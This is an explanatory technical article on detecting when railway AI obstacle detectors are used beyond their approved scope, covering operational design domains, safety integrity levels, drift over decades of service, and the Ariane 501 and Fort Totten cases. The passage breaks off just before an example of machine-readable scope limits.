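# Detecting when an AI system is used beyond its intended purpose in railways and other safety-critical transport

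## What counts as use beyond the intended purpose

Railways use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for track defects, plan maintenance and, on a small number of trains, watch the line ahead. Before a system that affects safety enters service, its supplier and operator have to show that it is safe enough for a stated task, under stated conditions, with staff relying on it in a stated way. Use beyond the intended purpose begins when the task, the conditions or the way staff rely on the system no longer matches what was stated. The evidence of safety then no longer covers what the system is doing, even if it still works well. *Railway AI Systems*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, links the problem to the long service life of railway equipment, during which everyone involved has to keep agreeing on the scope of use and someone has to notice when the system is operating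 outside the agreed conditions.

In a hypothetical case, a supplier builds a camera-based obstacle detector for a regional train and trains it on pictures taken on one 20-kilometre branch line in daylight and clear weather. An assessor accepts it for that line, with that camera, at up to 60 km/h. The detector sounds an alert in the cab when it finds a person, a vehicle or another large object on the track. The driver keeps watching the line and decides whether to brake.

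### Four ways of leaving scope

Conditions can change even when nobody has decided to use the detector differently. For example, fog on the line or snow on the rails can make the camera's images unlike those the supplier collected.

A system can end up outside its intended purpose because the place or the equipment changes. The operator might lend the train to another line, which has tunnels, or a workshop might replace a broken camera with a newer model whose wider lens makes a distant person smaller in the picture. Moving to a faster line is especially risky because, at constant braking force, stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A train at 120 km/h therefore needs to detect an obstacle four times as far away as a train at 60 km/h. *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) restricts on-board sensing to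 trains that run on sight, slowly enough to stop within the visible distance, and to special cases such as entering a station.

The task can change even when the operating conditions don't. For example, the maintenance department might notice that the camera also records bushes growing towards the track, and start using the detector's output to plan cutting. Every picture still comes from the approved line on a clear day, but the supplier trained the detector on people and vehicles, and nobody has measured how much vegetation it misses.

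An obstacle detector meant to advise the driver can end up determining when the train brakes, even if the train, the weather and the software stay the same. After months of correct alerts, the driver may look up less often, or a manager may rewrite the rules so that the driver brakes only on an alert. If the driver and the detector each miss one obstacle in 100, and their mistakes are independent (a generous assumption, since fog hampers both), together they miss one in 10,000. Once the driver stops looking, one obstacle in 100 is missed.

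A single event can take a system beyond its intended purpose in several ways at once. A diversion on a winter night changes where the system is used and in what conditions, and a driver who doesn't know the line may rely more on the alerts.

### The basic terms

The *intended purpose* is the use, including its context and conditions, for which the supplier designed and documented the system. Legislation has its own definitions, which matter when a change needs approval. The *agreed scope* is the more specific set of tasks, conditions, places, configuration and degree of reliance that the supplier, operator and assessor have accepted in writing. *Out-of-scope use* is any use that falls outside at least one element of the agreed scope, whether or not harm follows.

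The agreed scope includes the system's *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of operating conditions that engineers designed it for. The term comes from automated road driving, and a German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, adapted it to rail in 2025. The *target operational domain* is the set of real conditions that the system may meet where it runs, and it can be wider than the ODD. If the branch line has twenty foggy mornings a year, fog is in the detector's target operational domain but outside its ODD. On each of those mornings the train makes an *ODD exit*, and a *fallback*, some safer mode of running, has to take over. Here the fallback might be to switch off the alerts and send the driver a message to rely on eyesight alone. A check on weather and location would catch the fog but miss the vegetation survey and the inattentive driver.

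An approval is based on a *safety case*, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case usually contains *application conditions*, which are rules the user must follow for the argument to hold, such as cleaning the lens before each shift.

The strength of evidence required depends on the *safety integrity level* (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the range for SIL 1 as one to ten dangerous failures per million hours of operation. For SIL 4, the range is one to ten per billion hours, or one failure in roughly 11,000 to 114,000 years of continuous operation.

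The *grade of automation* (GoA) describes how work is divided between staff and machine. The table uses the definitions that Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon take from the international standards for urban rail.

| Grade | Who drives | Who watches the track | Staff required on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, on sight | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver, on a route that the signalling secures | Driver | Driver |
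| GoA2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | System | System | Attendant |
| GoA4 | System | System | None |

A high grade of automation does not imply AI. Metros can run driverless with conventional control because their tracks are closed to outsiders. Regional lines are open to cars, deer and trespassers. Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* that the European Train Control System (ETCS), the standard equipment that enforces speed and movement limits, was not designed to detect obstacles. A person or another system therefore has to watch the track ahead.

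### Why a trained model answers anyway

A trained model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. During training, software feeds the model labelled pictures, compares each output with the correct label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the outputs mostly match the labels. The model then separates "person" from "empty track" using these numbers rather than a hand-written rule that describes a person.

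In operation the same calculation runs on every new picture, including pictures that resemble nothing in the training data. Consider a model with two possible answers, "clear" and "obstacle". It computes a score $z$ for each, and a common final step converts the scores into shares:

$$p_{\text{clear}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{clear}}}}{e^{z_{\text{clear}}} + e^{z_{\text{obstacle}}}}$$

A score of 4 for "clear" and 0 for the other answer gives "clear" a share of 98 per cent. The two shares add up to one for any picture, even one showing only fog, because the formula compares the answers only with each other and has no term for how familiar the picture is. Detectors that draw boxes around objects have a related weakness. In thick fog they may draw no box, which is the same output they give for an empty track.

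Conventional railway equipment often behaves differently because its designers made sure that faults would show. A track circuit passes a current through the rails, and a train's wheels short-circuit it. If a wire breaks or the power fails, the current also stops, and the signaller sees the track marked as occupied. Rust or crushed leaves can still hide a train by insulating its wheels from the rails, but engineers can list such causes in advance, whereas there is no end to the unfamiliar pictures a trained model could receive. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, warn that even high-performing models remain vulnerable to *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, meaning input that differs materially from the training data.

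Unfamiliar input and out-of-scope use overlap, but they are different. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a talk on a German research project for driverless regional trains, presents experiments in which a monitoring program flags a shopping trolley as out-of-distribution (OOD) because the project's operational design domain (ODD) for that test did not list trolleys. If the trolley were on the imagined branch line on a sunny day, the use would be in scope even if no training picture contained a trolley, because the operator bought the detector to find large objects on the track.

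### Faults, errors and attacks

Three other kinds of event can look like out-of-scope use from the cab. They call for different remedies.

| Event | Example | Use within scope? | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The camera loses power | Yes | Repair |
| Error inside the scope | The detector misses a person on a clear day | Yes | Count the miss against the target; improve the model |
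| Deliberate attack | Someone alters what the camera sees in order to mislead the model | Yes | Security measures |
| Out-of-scope use | The train runs on an unassessed line | No | Stop, restrict or assess the new use |

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Snow in the air is a condition, but snow caked on the lens could count as a condition, a malfunction or a breach of the cleaning rule, depending on how the parties wrote the scope. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe attacks that use adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully constructed alterations that make a model give the wrong answer and that a person may not be able to see. These attacks can happen even when the weather, place, task and reliance on the system are all within scope.

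An AI system can make errors within its approved scope, so a collision on a clear day doesn't prove that anyone used it wrongly. The safe.trAIn project set a target of 1 per cent for the probability of failure on demand, aiming to match a human driver overall. Zeller equates that probability with one minus recall, where recall is the share of obstacles present that the system detects. A detector that exactly meets the target will therefore miss, on average, one obstacle in 100 under approved conditions.

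Out-of-scope use is often harmless. If the imagined train spends a week on a neighbouring line and meets no obstacle, nothing happens. If the maintenance department uses the pictures only to decide where to send a worker with a saw, the worst result may be a wasted trip. These uses still count as out of scope, because a good outcome over a short period is very weak evidence about the risk. If a detector misses one obstacle in ten on average, ten times the safe.trAIn target, and meets ten obstacles in a season, it still has a 35 per cent chance of detecting them all.

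### AI in railways in late 2026

Inspection and maintenance are the established uses. Swiss Federal Railways looks for track defects with diagnostic trains and AI instead of sending staff to walk the line, according to Le News' *How Swiss Rail uses AI to find track defects* (2026). Railways have also begun to buy obstacle detectors that advise the driver. Israel Railways ordered ten from Rail Vision for $1.4 million, as Augusteijn reported in *Rail Vision secures first deal for AI-based obstacle detection systems* (2023). RTTNews' *Rail Vision gets approval for installation of MainLine systems on Israel Railways* reports that the MainLine systems were certified for installation on passenger locomotives. Rail Vision (2026) announced in June that its shunting-yard detector had become part of a commercial yard-safety product.

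Most trains that act on what their sensors detect are still being tested. The closest match to the running example is EDITA, a converted Czech railcar owned by the signalling company AŽD. AŽD says it covered more than 3,000 kilometres with passengers between April and early October 2025. It ran on one line, about 20 kilometres long, at up to 60 km/h. Expats.cz's *Czechia's first driverless passenger train takes to the railways* describes two front cameras and a lidar, a laser scanner, whose readings determine whether the train slows, sounds its horn or stops. AŽD's chief executive says the train stopped only for real obstacles, including a herd of sheep, a hare and a car that had ignored the stop signal at a level crossing. The company doesn't report how many obstacles the train met or missed, so it is unclear whether EDITA would meet a 1 per cent target. Gurnik and colleagues, several of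 them AŽD engineers, call EDITA an experimental vehicle and describe further tests planned for 2026.

Germany's AutomatedTrain project has the narrower aim of moving empty trains between depot and station. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents* limits the scope to trips without passengers at no more than 40 km/h. Siemens Mobility's test train has made such journeys without a driver, according to the company's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, and Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) places its presentation at a site in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September. A converted Stuttgart suburban train has no authorisation to run driverless on the public network, so a qualified driver drives it while the detector runs passively, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple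 Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026). Engineers call this *shadow mode*, meaning that the system processes live data but its output controls nothing. Another German project plans vehicle tests with AI obstacle detection for 2028, according to DLR's *RemODtrAIn project launch*.

Moscow has gone furthest with passengers. One train on the city's orbital railway has carried them since 2024 with a driver in the cab, in what Stolchnev and Yashchenko (2026) call a highly automated test mode in *Russian Railways to introduce 60 driverless EMUs on Moscow Central Circle*. The driver monitors the train, works the doors and takes control in an emergency, according to Belov and Savenkova (2024) in *World’s first GoA3 passenger rail service launched by RZD*. Four trams with cameras, lidar and radar were also running with drivers aboard by April 2026. The first tram had covered 29,000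 kilometres, Stolchnev and Yashchenko report in *Moscow to launch 15 highly automated trams by the end of 2026*. Both the train and the trams are labelled GoA3, which by the standard definition needs no driver, so the label describes the equipment better than how it is currently operated.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues state that railways currently apply AI only to functions that are not safety-critical, because existing standards do not fully address AI and familiar software checks, such as measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised, are of little use for assessing a trained model. They also observe that models are typically designed to reach 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, far short of what a SIL requires. Accuracy is a share of answers, so it must be converted into failures per hour before it can be compared with a SIL. If a train meets one obstacle in 1,000 hours and the detector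 misses 1 per cent of them, it produces one dangerous miss in 100,000 hours, just outside the SIL 1 range. For the same detector to reach SIL 4, obstacles would have to be rarer than one in a million hours. Obstacles are more frequent than that on every open regional line, so the engineers' conclusion still holds.

Regulators have not closed the gap either. In May 2026, Britain's Office of Rail and Road (ORR) still had to clarify the safety risks of AI and its own expectations. *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (ORR, 2026) lists this among the regulator's first actions, with publication due by the end of September.

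The Alstom statement fits the deployments above if it describes only approved products in which AI alone carries a safety function, but it is too strong as a description of everything AI does on railways. EDITA brakes for cars with passengers on board. A rail crack that inspection software misses can derail a train, so whether track inspection is "non-critical" depends on which other inspections remain. The Moscow vehicles fit the statement only because a driver backs up the software. A conventional program can also serve as the backup. *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?*, CLEARSY's study for the International Union of Railways, proposes that a model identify clear track and a separate controller check the answer against fixed rules, such as the geometry of the rails, so that safety depends on the controller alone.

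The word "critical" describes how much people and other equipment rely on the output, and that reliance can change faster than the software. Moscow's transport department intends to run 350 driverless trams by 2030. The cameras and the model may be unchanged when the driver leaves the cab, but an obstacle they miss can then cause a collision that the driver would have prevented. Kilometres run with a driver aboard are therefore only partial evidence for running without one.

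## How use moves out of scope over decades of railway service

The agreed scope describes a railway as it was on one date, but the train that carries the AI system may run for another 30 years. ORR puts the typical service life of a British rail vehicle at 30 to 35 years, and Chiltern Railways' fleet had reached an average age of 30.9. Across Britain, the average passenger vehicle was 16.7 years old in March 2025, according to ORR. In 1993 a minister told Parliament that trains had design lives of 25 to 40 years and signalling had design lives of 20 years or more (Hansard, 1993). No trained obstacle detector has been in service for nearly that long, so evidence about a full service life has to come from older equipment.

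### Parts and models age at different rates

Comparable figures are hard to find for cameras, processors and trained models, but these clearly don't all last as long as the train. The Rail Delivery Group, which represents British train operators, warns that spares become scarce and parts become obsolete as trains approach midlife. DB ESG's *Digital Engineering Service*, a page that advertises replacement parts, adds that some of the original makers no longer exist and that their drawings are lost. If a maker supported the camera on the imagined branch-line train for ten years, the train would need three more generations of camera over a 35-year life.

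A trained model's parameters don't change with age, but after 20 years they may no longer suit the line. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, expect suppliers to keep updating the models on driverless trains because operation reveals anomalies, the surroundings change, and new legislation can make new tests compulsory. They note that railways have traditionally updated safety software only every several months or years because reassessment takes so long.

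Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, set minimum requirements for AI that makes safety decisions without human support. One is that the operating environment must not change. Their arithmetic shows why. If a system handles $n$ representative test cases without an error, its true error probability $p$ is at most about $3/n$, with 95 per cent confidence. At that limit the chance of $n$ correct answers in a row is only 5 per cent:

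$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding 300 obstacles out of 300 would therefore support a claim that a detector meets the safe.trAIn project's 1 per cent target. Suppose that ten years later one obstacle in ten is of a kind the tests never included. The old results don't cover those obstacles, so in the worst case the detector misses them all. The upper limit on its miss rate becomes 0.9 × 1 per cent plus 0.1 × 100 per cent, or almost 11 per cent. The real rate would probably be much lower, but the old tests can't show that.

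### What changes, and who would notice

**Vegetation, structures and climate.** A camera's view of the line changes as bushes grow, a landowner puts up a noise barrier, or wetter winters leave water standing between the rails. *RTS functional priority routemaps* (Rail Technical Strategy, 2024) lists resilience to a changing climate among the aims of Britain's rail industry. The track crew would notice the bushes, but it checks whether they touch a train or hide a signal and has no reason to consider how they look to a camera. The supplier would not know about any of these changes unless someone sent it recent pictures.

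A high overall score can hide a model's poor performance on something it wasn't trained to do. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, tested models that mark the vegetation in a picture, and scored them from 0 to 100 on how well the marked area overlapped the true one. One model was trained on an older railway dataset whose annotators hadn't labelled plants on the track itself. It scored 84.7 over whole pictures but 16.7 between the rails. A model of the same design, trained on pictures with those plants labelled, scored 90.0 and 60.3. The scores between the rails come from only 65 pictures, but the gap is wide.

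**Transfer to another route.** When the operator lends the train to another line, the rostering office and the driver know at once. The supplier may never find out, and rostering staff don't normally check a camera's training data before they assign a train. It is uncertain how much accuracy a detector loses on a new line. Bätz and colleagues studied a larger change, from everyday photographs to railway scenes, using average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections. One detector scored 54.5 for persons after training on everyday photographs and 71.2 after further training on railway pictures. Two branch lines resemble each other far more than everyday photographs resemble railway scenes, so the loss from a transfer should usually be smaller, though a line with tunnels could be an exception. Retraining can also do harm. After training on the same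 railway pictures, a second detector got better at detecting persons but worse at detecting bicycles.

Use can move out of scope when an obsolete part is replaced by a near-equivalent. In a report for ORR and the infrastructure manager Network Rail, the consultancy GHD defines an obsolete item as one no longer available from its manufacturer to the original specification, so the replacement is likely to differ in some way. Workshop staff would notice a different voltage or a bracket that doesn't fit, but they can't see how a change in a sensor's view affects the model.

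Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of camera position in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*. In a driving simulator, they filmed the same road scenes with two sets of six identical cameras. One set was positioned as on a sport utility vehicle, and the other was 50 centimetres lower and closer together, as on a small car. They trained six detectors on each set and tested them on the other. Average precision fell by a mean of 19.6 points. The drop was about the same in either direction, so the main cause was that the detectors had adapted to one arrangement, not that the cameras were lower. The most robust design lost about 7 points and the least robust lost 37.

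The tests used simulated roads, and the detectors had to place objects in three dimensions, which depends more on camera geometry than a simple cab alert does. For a workshop, though, the variation between detector designs is more worrying than the average loss, because a camera's data sheet doesn't show how a particular detector will perform with it. The researchers cut the loss on the small-car set from 18.5 points to 7.8 by using the original recordings to generate images from the new camera position and retraining the detectors on them. A railway could do the same only if someone still had the training data.

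Even a camera that is never replaced can degrade. In the experiments reported in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026), a detector tended to miss more pedestrians as image quality fell, but its detections remained mostly correct. A clouded lens might therefore produce few of the false alarms that drivers would complain about.

**New trains and clothing in the scene.** A camera system can move out of scope when a neighbouring operator buys trains with dark fronts or track workers get jackets in a new colour. The manager who orders the jackets knows when they will change but wouldn't connect the change with a camera. Drivers probably wouldn't report it either, because they can see the new jackets well. The effect depends on how varied the training pictures were. A varied set might well cover a new jacket, but some datasets are narrow. Bätz and colleagues point out that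 all 12,205 pictures in RailGoerl24, a public railway dataset of people and bicycles, come from one location.

**Revised operating rules.** Suppose the operator re-lays the track on the branch line and raises the speed limit from 60 to 80 km/h. At constant braking force, the braking distance grows by 78 per cent, so the detector has to find a person much farther away, where the person covers fewer pixels. The operations department, which wrote the new rule, would notice the effect on the detector only if it knew that the safety case assumed a detection range. The same applies to a rule that makes drivers rely more on the alerts.

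**Loss of the supplier or of experienced staff.** If the supplier closes, the training data and the reasons for the system's limits may be lost. The purchasing department would hear of the closure, but maintenance staff might notice only when they had a question nobody could answer. The retirement of an experienced employee is easier to overlook, because the documents remain and only unwritten knowledge is lost. Either loss makes every other change on the list harder to recognise.

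### Ariane 501: reused software on a different flight path

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

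One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a feature that let the launch team restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. The team used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it for consistency with Ariane 4.

In flight, this software calculated a value related to horizontal speed and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value passed the limit. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The backup, running identical software, had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to an extreme position.

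The engineers knew that seven variables could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Ariane 4's flight path kept this value within the limit. For Ariane 5, the project partners agreed to leave the new flight path out of the unit's specification. The specification also declared no restrictions on use, so reviewers had no stated limit to compare with the new rocket. The board recommended that engineers search the software for unstated assumptions, make all restrictions on use explicit and include flight-path data in specifications and tests.

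The guidance software was not AI, but a supplier that reuses a trained detector on a faster line could make the same mistake by not recording the conditions that always held on the old line. Two identical detectors would also be poor backups for each other. The technical failure is less comparable. An engineer can find a limit of 32,767 by reading the code, and the board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. A trained model has no such limit written in its code and keeps producing outputs when used outside its scope, so such use is harder to find in advance and to notice when it happens.

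### Fort Totten: old and new parts in one track circuit

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The track circuit beneath the stationary train had failed to detect it, so the automatic control system sent the following train a command to accelerate to 55 mph.

The transit authority was replacing ageing track circuits, some dating from the mid-1970s, for which it could no longer get spare parts. Its crews first changed the impedance bonds, which connect the circuit to the rails. A contractor changed the electronic modules later, so for a time new bonds from one manufacturer worked with old modules from another. Alstom, which had taken over the maker of the old modules, had advised customers against such combinations, and technicians said they had no procedure for adjusting them. Five days before the collision, a crew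 fitted a new bond to this circuit and had to raise the transmitter power from 30 to 55 per cent, after which the circuit detected almost no trains.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) that the mixture of parts did not cause the accident, although the sequence of events suggests that it did. The old modules generated a false signal that imitated the normal one, whichever type of bond the investigators connected. Tests across the network found the same fault in 82 circuits made entirely of original parts, while 26 circuits with mixed parts showed no loss of detection. The power increase was within the design limits and would have been harmless if the modules had been sound. The cause was therefore a malfunction, and the case does not prove that mixed parts are dangerous.

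The accident shows how a routine replacement can expose a hidden defect that the check afterwards fails to find. After two near-collisions in 2005, the authority had issued a bulletin telling technicians to test with a shunt, a connection across the rails that imitates a train's wheels, in the middle of the circuit as well as near the transmitter. None of the technicians interviewed after the accident knew of the bulletin, although they averaged 15 years' service. In the NTSB's tests, the circuit detected a shunt at the transmitter end but missed one in the middle, so the newer procedure would have revealed the fault.

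A track circuit is not AI either, and a trained model can't develop this electrical fault. But the failures would look alike to staff, because a wrong "clear" looks the same as a correct one. Testing a replacement camera with one person standing close to the train would be like testing only the end of the circuit. The comparison doesn't help in choosing a better test, because a trained model has no known weak spot like the middle of a circuit.

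### Do closed and regulated railways avoid the problem?

Trains follow fixed routes, operators record which vehicle runs where, and changes to safety equipment require paperwork. Braband and Schäbe observe that railways have simpler conditions of use than roads. These are good reasons to expect fewer unnoticed changes on railways. A transfer, a new camera and a revised rule each have a date and a responsible department, so an operator could catch most of them by adding a question about the AI system to a form that staff already fill in.

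The argument is weaker for slow changes, such as growing vegetation, because nobody formally records them. It also fits closed metros better than open regional lines, where Zeller and colleagues expect driverless trains to operate in an open world that is hard to specify in advance and prone to change. If a railway's surroundings change a fifth as fast as a road's but its equipment stays in use five times as long, the surroundings will change just as much over the equipment's life. Regulation can prolong a mismatch, because the old model stays on the train during a slow reassessment, even though the supplier has a better one.

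Records help only if someone acts on them. At Fort Totten, the maintenance centre opened a work order for the faulty circuit on the morning the crew fitted the new bond. Nobody acted on the order before the collision, while the authority's computers kept recording trains that the circuit had failed to detect.

### Events that should prompt a check of the scope

Most of the changes above come with an event that staff can watch for. Slow changes need a check on a fixed date, backed by statistical tests for drift. Approving a changed use is a separate step.

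| Event | Mechanism | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A flood, a season of heavy growth or a new structure beside the line | Vegetation, structures and climate | Whether recent pictures still resemble the training pictures, especially between the rails |
| The roster or a diversion puts the train on another line | Transfer to another route | Speed, tunnels, crossings and lighting against the agreed scope |
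| The workshop changes a camera, lens or processor, or moves a mounting | Replacement by a near-equivalent | Detection of test objects at the full required distance, before and after the work |
| An operator introduces new trains, or an employer changes its workwear | New trains and clothing in the scene | Detection on pictures of the new trains or clothing |
| Operations staff change a speed limit or the driver's duties | Revised operating rules | The detection distance and the degree of reliance that the safety case assumes |
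| The supplier ends support, changes owner or closes, or a key engineer leaves | Loss of the supplier or of experienced staff | Whether the operator holds the training data, the limits and the reasons for them |
| A year passes without any of these events | Slow changes in vegetation, climate, clothing or the camera itself | A sample of recent pictures, including the obstacles that the detector missed |

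## Writing the scope down so that a breach can be recognised

When a train moves to another line or gets a new camera, someone has to compare the new situation with a written limit. Suppose the contract for the imagined obstacle detector describes it as suitable "for regional lines in normal weather". On a foggy morning, the driver might think the detector is out of scope. The operator's lawyer could answer that fog is normal there because the line has twenty foggy mornings a year, and nothing in the contract would settle the argument.

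### From a sentence to a limit

To make such a sentence checkable, engineers replace its general words with *attributes*, which are observable properties. The formal scheme in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) gives every attribute a unit and a constraint. "Normal weather" might become light in lux, visibility in metres and rainfall in millimetres per hour. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a small industrial example, a model that detects defects in photographs of welds. Experts set limits that a short program can check: the brightness of the picture must fall within acceptable values, the part may be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, and it may sit up to five millimetres off position.

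The harder job is choosing the number. For visibility, one candidate is the distance the train needs to stop. If $v$ is the speed, $t$ the time before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration, that distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 60 km/h, with four seconds before the brakes act and a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, the train needs about 265 metres to stop. This doesn't show that the detector works when visibility is 265 metres. If visibility was at least two kilometres in all of the supplier's test pictures, the tests provide no evidence for poorer visibility, and the minimum visibility can't be set below two kilometres. The limit has to be the stricter of the two values, the calculated stopping distance or the lowest visibility tested.

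### What the railway lists took from the road

Engineers can start from an existing list of attributes. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets requirements for a taxonomy (a hierarchical list) of operating conditions for automated road vehicles. The taxonomy's three main branches are scenery (the fixed surroundings), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (whatever moves, including the vehicle itself).

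Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), went through the road list and decided what to keep, adapt or drop. They kept the classes for rain, snow and light, and dropped the edge of the drivable area because a train can't drift off its track. Their additions include stations, track gauge, train control systems, hail, temperature, humidity and the clearance gauge, which is the space around the track that has to stay free. They also list the colour of the rails, because some railways have white rails to keep them cool and an unfamiliar surface can confuse a sensor.

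The adopted weather classes are more useful as vocabulary than as limits. Snowfall counts as heavy when it cuts visibility below 500 metres, so visibilities of 450 and 150 metres fall into the same class. But a train that needs 265 metres to stop can stop within the distance it can see only at 450 metres. The list also leaves out combinations of weather conditions, which developers have to consider separately.

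The biggest change is a fourth branch, operational conditions, which the road standard does not have. It records whether the train carries passengers or freight, whether it is shunting, and which duties the system takes over from the crew, such as supervising the doors or talking to the dispatcher.

Under the KIT taxonomy, an ODD that names a zone includes everything normally found in that zone unless someone explicitly excludes it. An ODD for "branch lines" would therefore cover tunnels and ungated level crossings, even if the supplier never tested the detector near either. It is safer to name the line and give its start and end in kilometres.

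### DIN DKE SPEC 99004

DIN, the German standards body, published its own list in May 2025 as *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025). It grew out of the safe.trAIn project, and the consortium that wrote it included Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and TÜV Rheinland. Under DIN's business plan for the work (2024), the consortium was to take account of ISO 34503, its British predecessor PAS 1883, and OpenODD, a description format from the automotive association ASAM.

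The specification keeps the road standard's three branches and has no separate branch for operational tasks. Its main addition is an eleven-phase life cycle that links the ODD to the order in which railway engineers work. The table pairs phases from DIN with examples invented for the branch-line detector.

| Phase | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overall life cycle | Supplier and operator agree who maintains the ODD until the train retires |
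| 1 | Operational concept | A camera alerts the driver of a regional train |
| 2 | System definition and operational context | Describe the camera, the cab alert and the 20-kilometre line, including its fog |
| 3 | Risk analysis and evaluation | Work out what follows if the detector misses a person |
| 4 | System requirements | Detect a person early enough to stop from 60 km/h |
| 5 | ODD architecture: attributes and reduction | Choose light, visibility and speed as attributes; exclude darkness and fog |
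| 6 | Software and hardware requirements | Specify the lens and the computer |
| 7 | Design and implementation: data balancing, and strategies for testing, operation, monitoring and deployment | Collect enough pictures of each permitted condition; decide how to notice dusk |
| 8 | System validation | Test the detector on the line against the written limits |
| 9 | Deployment | Confirm that train and line match the limits before first use |
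| 10 | Operation and monitoring | Keep comparing conditions with the limits |

Phase 4 has the same number and subject in the specification as in EN 50126, the established European standard for railway reliability and safety, so a project can run the two side by side at first. Later phase numbers differ. Phase 10 is system acceptance in EN 50126 but operation and monitoring in the specification, so a project plan that refers only to "phase 10" would be ambiguous.

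An operator can't copy its limits from the document, which doesn't cover ODDs for individual routes or the assessment of an ODD. It also sets no requirements for the ODDs of assistance systems or of safety functions such as detecting people in a danger area. The branch-line detector is an assistance system that detects people, so its supplier can use the document's vocabulary and phases but has to justify every number independently. The document also reflects less consensus than a full standard, because the procedure doesn't require all interested parties to take part and DIN planned no public draft.

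### Is the list complete?

An ODD is complete if it classifies every condition the system may meet as either permitted or excluded. It is consistent if it never classifies the same condition as both. A scope that specifies both "daylight only" and "all timetabled trains" is inconsistent if the last train of the day runs after dark in December.

In *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*, Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024) regard an inadequate ODD as a major safety concern because the requirements, tests and safety case all depend on it. They propose a way to define and maintain the ODD during development and to collect evidence that it is sufficiently complete and consistent. They tried it on a fully automated railway system as part of safe.trAIn. Sufficient completeness is a realistic aim because nobody can list everything that might turn up on an open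 line, so the argument has to rest on how thoroughly people looked for possible conditions.

Fraunhofer's final report on safe.trAIn describes how the project developed its ODD and checked it for missing conditions. The team built a first version from car-industry ODDs and structured descriptions of railways. It then held workshops with groups of experts, whose representatives kept reviewing later versions. The team also compared the ODD with the project's own use case and developed software to compare ODDs with the labels in image data.

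The checks are not independent, though. If the railway list starts from a road list, reviewers may concentrate on the existing entries and miss something that never occurs on roads. Agreement between experts is by itself weak evidence that the list is complete. The Ariane 5 partners agreed to leave the new flight path out of the guidance unit's specification.

One remedy is to start from the railway line instead of the system. Hunter (2025), in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, distinguishes an ODD, which lists the hazards a given system can handle, from an operational domain model, which lists the hazards any system should expect in a place. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) objects to the usual definition of an ODD, the conditions a system was "specifically designed" for, because rolling stock combines older designs and it may be hard to say what the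 whole was designed for. On the branch line, somebody could ride in the cab for a year, note everything that appears, and mark each item as permitted or excluded. This would not work for a car that can go anywhere, but Hunter argues that railways are structured and repeatable enough for safety analysis route by route.

Experts have traditionally written ODDs by hand early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead sets out a mathematical framework for deriving them solely from data. This suits attributes such as image brightness, which people find hard to estimate, but is less helpful for conditions nobody recorded. For example, pictures from one summer can't show whether snow would matter.

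### Limits that software can read

Even a good list causes trouble if the supplier's image labels say "pedestrian" and the operator's documents say "trespasser". Fraunhofer developed a program called the ODD Workbench to keep such descriptions consistent. Engineers write the ODD as structured text, much like program code, and store each version so that they can trace changes. The description has several layers:

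- Taxonomy layers define the attributes. One might cover people and another buildings, and a layer for the particular application combines them.
- Restriction layers contain true-or-false statements about what is suitable, such as "speed is at most 60 km/h".
- Instance layers describe a situation, whether expected or measured, and can give a range or a set of options where the exact value is uncertain.
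- Mapping layers connect different names for the same thing, such as "pedestrian" and "trespasser".

For the branch-line detector, part of the restriction layer might amount to this:

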